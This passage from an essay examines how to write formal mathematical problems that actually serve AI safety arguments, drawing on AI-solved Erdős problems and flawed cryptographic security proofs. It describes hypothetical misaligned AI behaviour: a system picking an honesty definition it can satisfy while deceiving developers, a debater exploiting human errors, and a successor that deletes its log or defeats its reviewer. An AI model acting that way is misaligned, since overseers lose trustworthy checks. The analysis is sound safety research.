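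The reply turns a vague notion into a problem a theorist can work on, but a bridging assumption about ε remains. ε is the fraction of questions people get wrong within a particular range of questions. If people go wrong only on questions about deleted logs, they may be wrong on 1 percent of all questions but on every question in a debate about a deleted log. AISI therefore wants a protocol that stops a debater from concentrating on the questions people get wrong, even when nobody knows which ones those are. According to the reply, this still requires a big assumption about humans, though a weaker one than before.

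### Erdős Problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. One Friday night in November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave several of the open ones to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. Alexeev recounts in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that he woke up to an email saying Aristotle had solved Problem 124.

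The problem concerns a set of number bases, all at least 3, for which the values of 1/(d − 1) for each base d add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most one number for each base, where each number's digits in its base are all 0 or 1. For example, 20 is 13 + 7, where 13 is 111 in base 3 and 7 is 10 in base 7.

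Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, an entry in its library of conjectures written in Lean, now separates two versions. The harder one comes from a 1996 paper by Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li. It has two further conditions:

- Each number must end in at least k zeros in its own base, where k can be any whole number from 1 upward. This excludes 13, because 111 ends in a 1.
- The bases must have no common factor. If they were all even, every allowed number would be even, and no sum could be odd.

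When Erdős restated the problem in two collections that appeared in 1997, he left out the requirement about zeros. Aristotle proved this version. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the omission made the problem a consequence of a known result, Brown's criterion. The argument is short:

1. List all the powers of all the bases in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16.
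2. Suppose that the powers listed so far have a total of S, and that adding up some of them can produce every number up to S. If the next power, m, is no larger than S + 1, including it extends this to every number up to S + m.
3. For each base d, the powers smaller than m have a total of at least (m − 1)/(d − 1).
4. Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, S is at least m − 1. So m is never larger than S + 1, and the list produces every whole number.

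The argument works only if the list begins with 1. Under the 1996 conditions, the list for these bases begins with 3 or higher, so the argument fails at the first step.

People noticed the difference within hours. In Nguyễn's thread, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to check the statement before everyone got excited. Less than three hours later, Bloom explained that the proof was correct and that it answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source, but that it appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly.

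Lean could not detect this, and comparing the Lean statement with Erdős's 1997 wording wouldn't have revealed it either. The problem had changed between two of Erdős's publications, decades before anyone gave it to a computer. Bloom could identify the change because he knew the 1996 paper.

Alexeev found such mistakes more often than he had expected. The Lean version of Problem 480 had the condition m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, and Aristotle found a counterexample that depended on this mistake. The Lean version of Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis, which allowed Aristotle to find a trivial counterexample with a parameter of 2, while the known counterexample has a parameter of 212.

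### What AI systems can now prove

Problem 124 was easy, and Bloom compared it to a competition question. AI systems have since solved much harder ones. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes #728, solved in January, as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. The system combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports two larger advances from May. A Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. An internal OpenAI model then disproved a well-known 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation.

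Carefully chosen problems are still difficult for these systems. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom selected 68 of the 652 problems open in August for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 percent) with a budget of $300 per problem. By late October, Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI.

The number of proofs in Lean has grown even faster. In December 2025 Alexeev counted 17 Erdős problems with solutions in Lean. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) gives 318 for mid-October 2026.

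### When the statement is the scarce part

DeepMind's agent attempted 353 problems because those were the ones someone had already written in formal logic. Erdős problems are unusually easy to formalize, since Lean's library contains most of the necessary definitions. Buzzard pointed out that the library couldn't yet state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, because it lacked definitions of the two quantities that the conjecture equates. Mathematicians already know those definitions, so someone only has to translate them, but there is no agreed definition of an honest AI system to translate.

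Fast solvers can help researchers find bad formal statements. If a researcher gave Aristotle the first formal statement in the successor example, it might well return an agent that builds no successors, and the researcher would learn by the next morning that the statement needed work. This exposes only statements that are too easy. A theorem can be very hard to prove and still not address the safety need, and a stronger solver would only produce the irrelevant proof sooner.

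Correcting the statement is also harder in safety research. Bloom could compare the 1997 version of Problem 124 with a precise version from 1996. Unexploitable search has no earlier version with the right conditions, so someone has to compare each new statement with an informal argument about what a misaligned system might do. That takes time from people who understand the argument, and AI systems can produce proofs much faster than those people can read them. Bloom complains about AI-written papers, 100 to 200 pages long, that no human has read or will read. Lean can check the proofs in such papers if someone formalizes them, but a person still has to read the definitions.

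AISI expects AI systems to do much of the future alignment work and wants to know which problems people can safely give them. Proving a fixed statement in Lean is among the safest, because the developers don't have to trust the system that found the proof. Writing the statement is much riskier. There may be hundreds of plausible definitions of honesty, and a misaligned system asked to propose one could choose one it could satisfy while deceiving people. This is another case of the exploitable search problem, and developers can't use Lean to detect it.

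## How problem setters can keep a formal problem tied to its argument

Cryptographers have been turning security needs into mathematical definitions since 1982. If a definition leaves out something an attacker can do, an attacker eventually does it, and the cryptographers find out. Alignment researchers rarely get such clear corrections, so they can learn from how cryptographers have handled theirs.

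### The SSH proof and an attack outside its model

Secure Shell (SSH) is a protocol for logging in to remote computers without letting eavesdroppers read the traffic. In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) reported that its encryption was insecure. They proposed several small changes and proved that the changed versions would withstand an attacker who can tamper with messages. In a draft internet standard (2005), they wrote that encryption in applications that adopted the changes "will provably resist" such attacks.

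In the model behind the proof, the receiver takes a complete encrypted message and returns either the original text or a single error symbol. A real SSH receiver gets its data in pieces and has to know where each packet ends. The sender puts the packet's length in the first 32 bits and encrypts it with the rest. The receiver therefore has to decrypt the first block, read the length and wait for that much data before it can check the packet for tampering.

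In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, showed how to exploit this:

1. The attacker copies an encrypted block from the traffic, perhaps one that contains part of a password.
2. The attacker sends this block to the server as the start of a new packet.
3. The server decrypts the block and treats its first 32 bits as the packet's length.
4. The attacker sends random data, one block at a time, until the server reports that the packet has failed the tampering check.
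5. The amount of data sent up to that point reveals the length, and so the 32 bits that the server read.

These aren't yet the original 32 bits, because in CBC, the usual mode of encryption, the server combines each decrypted block with the encrypted block before it. But the attacker can see those encrypted blocks and undo the difference:

*p = p′ ⊕ c ⊕ c′*

Here p is the original text and p′ is what the server read. c and c′ are the encrypted blocks just before the copied block in its old and new positions, respectively. ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

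OpenSSH, the most popular SSH program, rejected lengths above 262,144 bytes and lengths that didn't fit a whole number of blocks. A random block passes both checks about once in 262,144 attempts, and a failed attempt ends the connection. An attacker could keep trying if the user's software reconnected each time and sent the same password. A simpler version of the attack recovered 14 bits about once in 16,384 attempts. Albrecht and colleagues first tested the attacks on an OpenSSH server they had altered so that more blocks would pass the first check. On an unaltered server, the 14-bit attack still worked several times, but the 32-bit attack didn't succeed in the time they had.

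The attack would also work against one of the repaired versions from 2002, if someone added it to OpenSSH in the obvious way. This version lets the attacker choose the block that comes before the copied one, so 16,400 connections would always be enough to recover 32 bits of a repeated password. Nobody had found a mistake in the proof, but it relied on the bridging assumption that a receiver handles each message as a whole, which real receivers don't do.

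Three other repaired versions do resist the attack, including one that uses a different encryption mode, counter mode. But Paterson and Watson (2010) recognized in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* that the old proof did not guarantee this. They built a new model that accounts for the length field and for data arriving in pieces, and proved that SSH in counter mode is secure in it. Later work corrected and extended another model of this kind. For *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues scanned the internet in late 2015 and early 2016. They found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack and another 20,000 vulnerable to a new attack that got around OpenSSH's fix.

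### Definitions that people can argue about

The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway thinks definitions changed his field more than new algorithms or proofs did. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), he says that a good definition captures an idea about privacy or authenticity, and that making it formal is only a means to that end. He adds in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012) that definitions are "invented by man" and not discovered. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a definition is good, even if everything proved from it is correct.

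Rogaway gives an example from his work with Mihir Bellare on session keys, the temporary secrets that two computers share during one conversation. Their definition tests an attacker by giving it either the real key or a random one and asking which it is. The attacker may also make some computers reveal their keys. Without further rules, no protocol could be secure, because the attacker could ask for the key being tested. Bellare and Rogaway didn't count that as a successful attack, but they also required the test to be the attacker's last move. The cryptographer Charles Rackoff found that a protocol could meet this definition and still be unsafe for some applications that used the key, so they dropped the requirement.

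Rogaway says that first attempts at a complex definition usually contain poor choices or outright mistakes, but that a good definition is valuable anyway. People can also overlook the need for a definition. Cryptographers had separate definitions for keeping a message private and showing it was authentic, and they assumed that anyone who wanted both could just do both, but there are several ways to combine the two, and some don't work. After researchers defined the combined goal around 2000, the US National Security Agency proposed a scheme for it. Rogaway broke the scheme in less than a day, which he credits to knowing from the definition what an attack had to achieve.

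Rogaway judges a definition mainly by how many people use it and whether they say interesting things with it. This standard is risky for alignment, where researchers may use a definition simply because it gives them theorems. Rogaway is aware of the danger. His first paper with Bellare on this subject was mostly about proving to someone that you are present, because that was the popular problem of the day. He came to think this goal was nearly pointless, since someone who proves they are present may leave a moment later, and he complains that pointless goals don't bother people nearly enough.

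### How people read security proofs

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have been criticizing security proofs since 2004. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), they say that non-specialists take "proof" to mean complete certainty and don't expect to have to read one. They prefer the word "argument", because people feel free to question an argument. A security proof needs to come with a description of the protocol, definitions and assumptions. Ideally, someone also interprets the theorem for practitioners without claiming more than it proves.

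One of their examples is Bluetooth, where two devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, each with an x and a y coordinate. Each device then calculates a six-digit number from the exchange, and the owner checks that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this is secure. His proof treated a point as a single object and used all of it in the calculation, but real devices used only the x coordinates. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann described an attacker who intercepts the points and changes both y coordinates to zero. The six-digit numbers still match, and a quarter of the time both devices end up with zero as their secret key.

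Security proofs for the encryption that protects web traffic have more than once failed to cover a real attack. A 2001 proof left out the padding that fills the last block of a message, and attackers exploited the padding in 2003. The designers changed the protocol, and in 2011 other researchers proved the new version secure, assuming that an attacker can't tell why a message was rejected. A timing attack violated that assumption in 2013. The 2018 version of the protocol dropped this mode of encryption.

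Many cryptographers disliked the criticism by Koblitz and Menezes (2007), who wrote in *Another look at "provable security"* that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is "often of limited relevance" to the security of cryptographic systems. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, replied to the version already online and called their claims "utterly wrong". An attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for whatever the designer didn't expect, so the designer's intuition about likely attacks is of little use. A rigorous proof covers every strategy open to an attacker with the stated computing power, including strategies nobody has thought of.

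He also objects to the suggestion that designers who have to assume something might as well assume that the whole system is secure. Some assumptions are much easier to judge than others. For example, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Researchers showed that hard problems have such proofs if some calculations are easy to perform and hard to reverse. That assumption is far easier to believe than the existence of the proofs, which is counterintuitive.

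The SSH case supports part of each position. The proof covered every strategy in its model, but the attackers used one outside it, so Goldreich's argument depends on a definition that includes everything a real attacker can do. Informal inspection had done no better, since most people who had looked at SSH thought it was secure. Because Bellare and his co-authors had written their model down, others could later identify exactly what was missing. Alignment researchers have a similar reason to want rigour, since a misaligned AI system might also look for whatever its developers overlooked. Getting the definition right is harder for them than it was for Paterson and Watson, who could read OpenSSH's code, because the AI system doesn't exist yet.

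### What to write down before anyone starts on the proof

These cases, together with the alignment work so far, suggest some practices for people who set formal problems on behalf of a safety need.

The setter should begin by writing the sentence in a safety case that a solution would support. Demski's view that a safety technique is only as good as its safety argument applies to theorems too, since a theorem can't strengthen an argument it has no place in. Writing the sentence also exposes exaggeration. "This protocol resists tampering" is a claim about software, whereas the 2002 theorem supported only "this protocol resists tampering if the receiver handles whole messages". The drawback is that researchers may have to commit to an argument before they understand the subject, and their theorem may lose its purpose if the argument fails.

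Next, the setter should list the bridging assumptions separately, so that readers can challenge them one at a time. As Goldreich advises, each assumption should be easier to judge than the conclusion. Koblitz and Menezes criticize security proofs whose main assumption is a thinly disguised version of the conclusion. Any such list will omit assumptions nobody noticed, and readers may assume a long list is complete.

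The setter should then try to cheat by looking for a trivial solution and for one that satisfies the statement without meeting the need. ARC's breaker does this to proposed training methods, and anyone can do it to a problem statement in an afternoon. But every cheat the setter blocks adds a condition, and a statement with a dozen conditions is hard to work on. For the basic components of a system, Rogaway prefers a simple definition over a more faithful but complicated one, even when the simple one gives the attacker unrealistic powers.

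It also helps if problem setters say in advance what a negative answer would mean. Otherwise they can dismiss a refutation by changing a detail. Koblitz and Menezes imagine a researcher who works hard to show that an assumption behind a protocol is false, after which the protocol's promoters produce a new proof from a slightly different assumption. The researcher has wasted the effort, and others will be less willing to try. But a setter who promises to abandon an approach if the answer is negative might have to abandon it over a technicality, so the promise needs an exception for faulty wording, like the one Neyman made for ARC's conjecture.

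### What to do once results arrive

Some bridging assumptions can be tested on real systems. Albrecht and colleagues found their attack by studying how OpenSSH handled each kind of error, and they argue that reading a protocol's specification isn't enough. The debate researchers learned about obfuscated arguments by having people debate. Such tests are slow, and they can mislead because an assumption that holds for today's AI models may fail for more capable ones. A passed test could then make people trust the assumption too much.

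When a solution satisfies the formal statement but misses its purpose, the setter should revise the statement and announce the change. A definition can also become inadequate even if nobody changes it, because people find new uses for it. The standard definition of a secure digital signature dates from 1984, when nobody had a reason to claim someone else's signature as their own. An online lottery creates such a reason, because if Alice signs her winning number and Bob can create a key that makes her signature look like his, he can collect her prize. In 2015 someone found an attack of this kind on a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to identify themselves, and its designers fixed the protocol before release.

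Demski has revised his own problem. He now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and wants a model closer to what happens in AI companies. In this model, one logical inductor stands for human scientific and philosophical progress and another for progress in AI, and he asks when the first should trust the second. But every revision leaves behind theorems about the old version, and someone has to work out which of them still matter.

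Finally, solvers need to be able to talk to the setter. In his mentor profile, Demski tells applicants that their fit is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. A strong philosopher with almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or check proofs, while a strong mathematician with no philosophy "might struggle to understand what assumptions and theorems are useful/interesting". He would consider either kind of applicant. A setter who answers questions can supply some of the philosophical skill that such a mathematician lacks.

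The setter can learn from these conversations too. When Rogaway worked at IBM, the security staff kept talking about a system called Kerberos, but nobody could explain what problem it was meant to solve. He decided to assume that their concern was real, and this led him to session keys. But regular contact takes up the time of the few people who know the whole safety argument, and it makes solvers more likely to come to share the setter's blind spots.

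### An illustration: approving a successor

The following problem about self-trust is an invented illustration of these practices and doesn't come from any published list.

- Claim it would support: "If our system approves a successor, the successor will not delete its log while doing the tasks on this list of 1,000."
- Setting: a program A does tasks and also reviews candidate successors by reading their code. A has b computing steps for each review. A candidate can use 100 × b steps on each task, so A can't simulate even one task in full.
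- Problem: find a program A and a class C of candidates such that A approves no candidate in C that would delete the log, and approves every candidate in C that would keep the log and complete at least 900 tasks.
- Conditions on C: it contains A itself with the larger computing budget, and this version keeps the log and completes at least 900 tasks. It contains more programs than A has room to list. Developers can tell whether a program belongs to C without already knowing whether it would delete the log.
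- Bridging assumptions: the real successor belongs to C. The listed tasks resemble its real work. Nobody changes its code after the review. Falsifying the log counts as deleting it.
- Meaning of a negative answer: if no A works for any class that could include a realistic successor, developers shouldn't rely on a system's own approval and need a separate check.

The limit on computing steps enforces the Vingean principle, by which Demski and colleagues judged their tiling theorems. Most of the other conditions are there to prevent cheating:

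| Cheat | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| A rejects every candidate | A must approve the useful ones that keep the log |
| A is harmful, and correctly rejects a larger version of itself | The larger version must be useful and keep the log |
| A's programmer supplies a list of the right answers | C contains more programs than A can list |
| Every program in C carries a truthful label, "safe" or "unsafe" | Developers must be able to recognize C without knowing which programs delete the log |

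It is easy to prove that no A works if C contains every possible program. One candidate in C then runs A's review on its own code, which takes only b steps. It deletes the log if A approves it, and keeps the log and does all its tasks if A rejects it, so A is wrong either way. This is no reason for developers to give up, since a solver can leave such candidates out of C. But the first bridging assumption must then include the claim that the real successor is not such a program, and a hostile successor might be one.

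The fixed safety module from the 2013 debate also remains an easy solution. Every program in C could have a module that always blocks deletion of the log, and A could approve them all. This is a valid answer to the claim as written. A setter who also wants to cover safeguards that no fixed module can enforce needs a different claim, which will be much harder to state.

### Theory whose use appears later

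The main objection to all this is that nobody can tell in advance which theory will be useful. Rogaway says that definitions are best judged in retrospect, and the early history of cryptography supports him. The first definitions of security described what happens as keys grow without limit, and they led to slow, complicated constructions. Practitioners found the work alienating, and they and the theorists went to separate conferences. If funders in the 1980s had required every theorem to support a named claim about a real product, they might have rejected much of this work. Yet practitioners later adopted some of its ideas, such as the need for randomness in public-key encryption. Without randomness, anyone could check a guess at a message by encrypting the guess and comparing the result with the ciphertext.

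The same history also shows the value of attending to relevance. Bellare and Rogaway wanted theory that practitioners could use, so they replaced the old definitions with ones that give numbers for a particular system. Researchers then began to look for tighter guarantees and for protocols that allowed them. Rogaway (2016) argues in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* that work in the field reflects its community's sensibilities more than what the community sets out to study. If so, a community that never asks what its theorems are for may drift towards whatever it enjoys proving.

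A funder can allow for both possibilities by applying the practices only to theory that someone offers as support for a safety argument. Other theory could have its own budget, and researchers wouldn't need to name a claim or pretend to have one. Their results wouldn't count as progress on safety until somebody found a use for them and wrote down the missing assumptions. This protects unusual ideas, but the funder has little to go on except the researchers' ability. Open Philanthropy was in a similar position when it increased its grant to MIRI because of logical induction.
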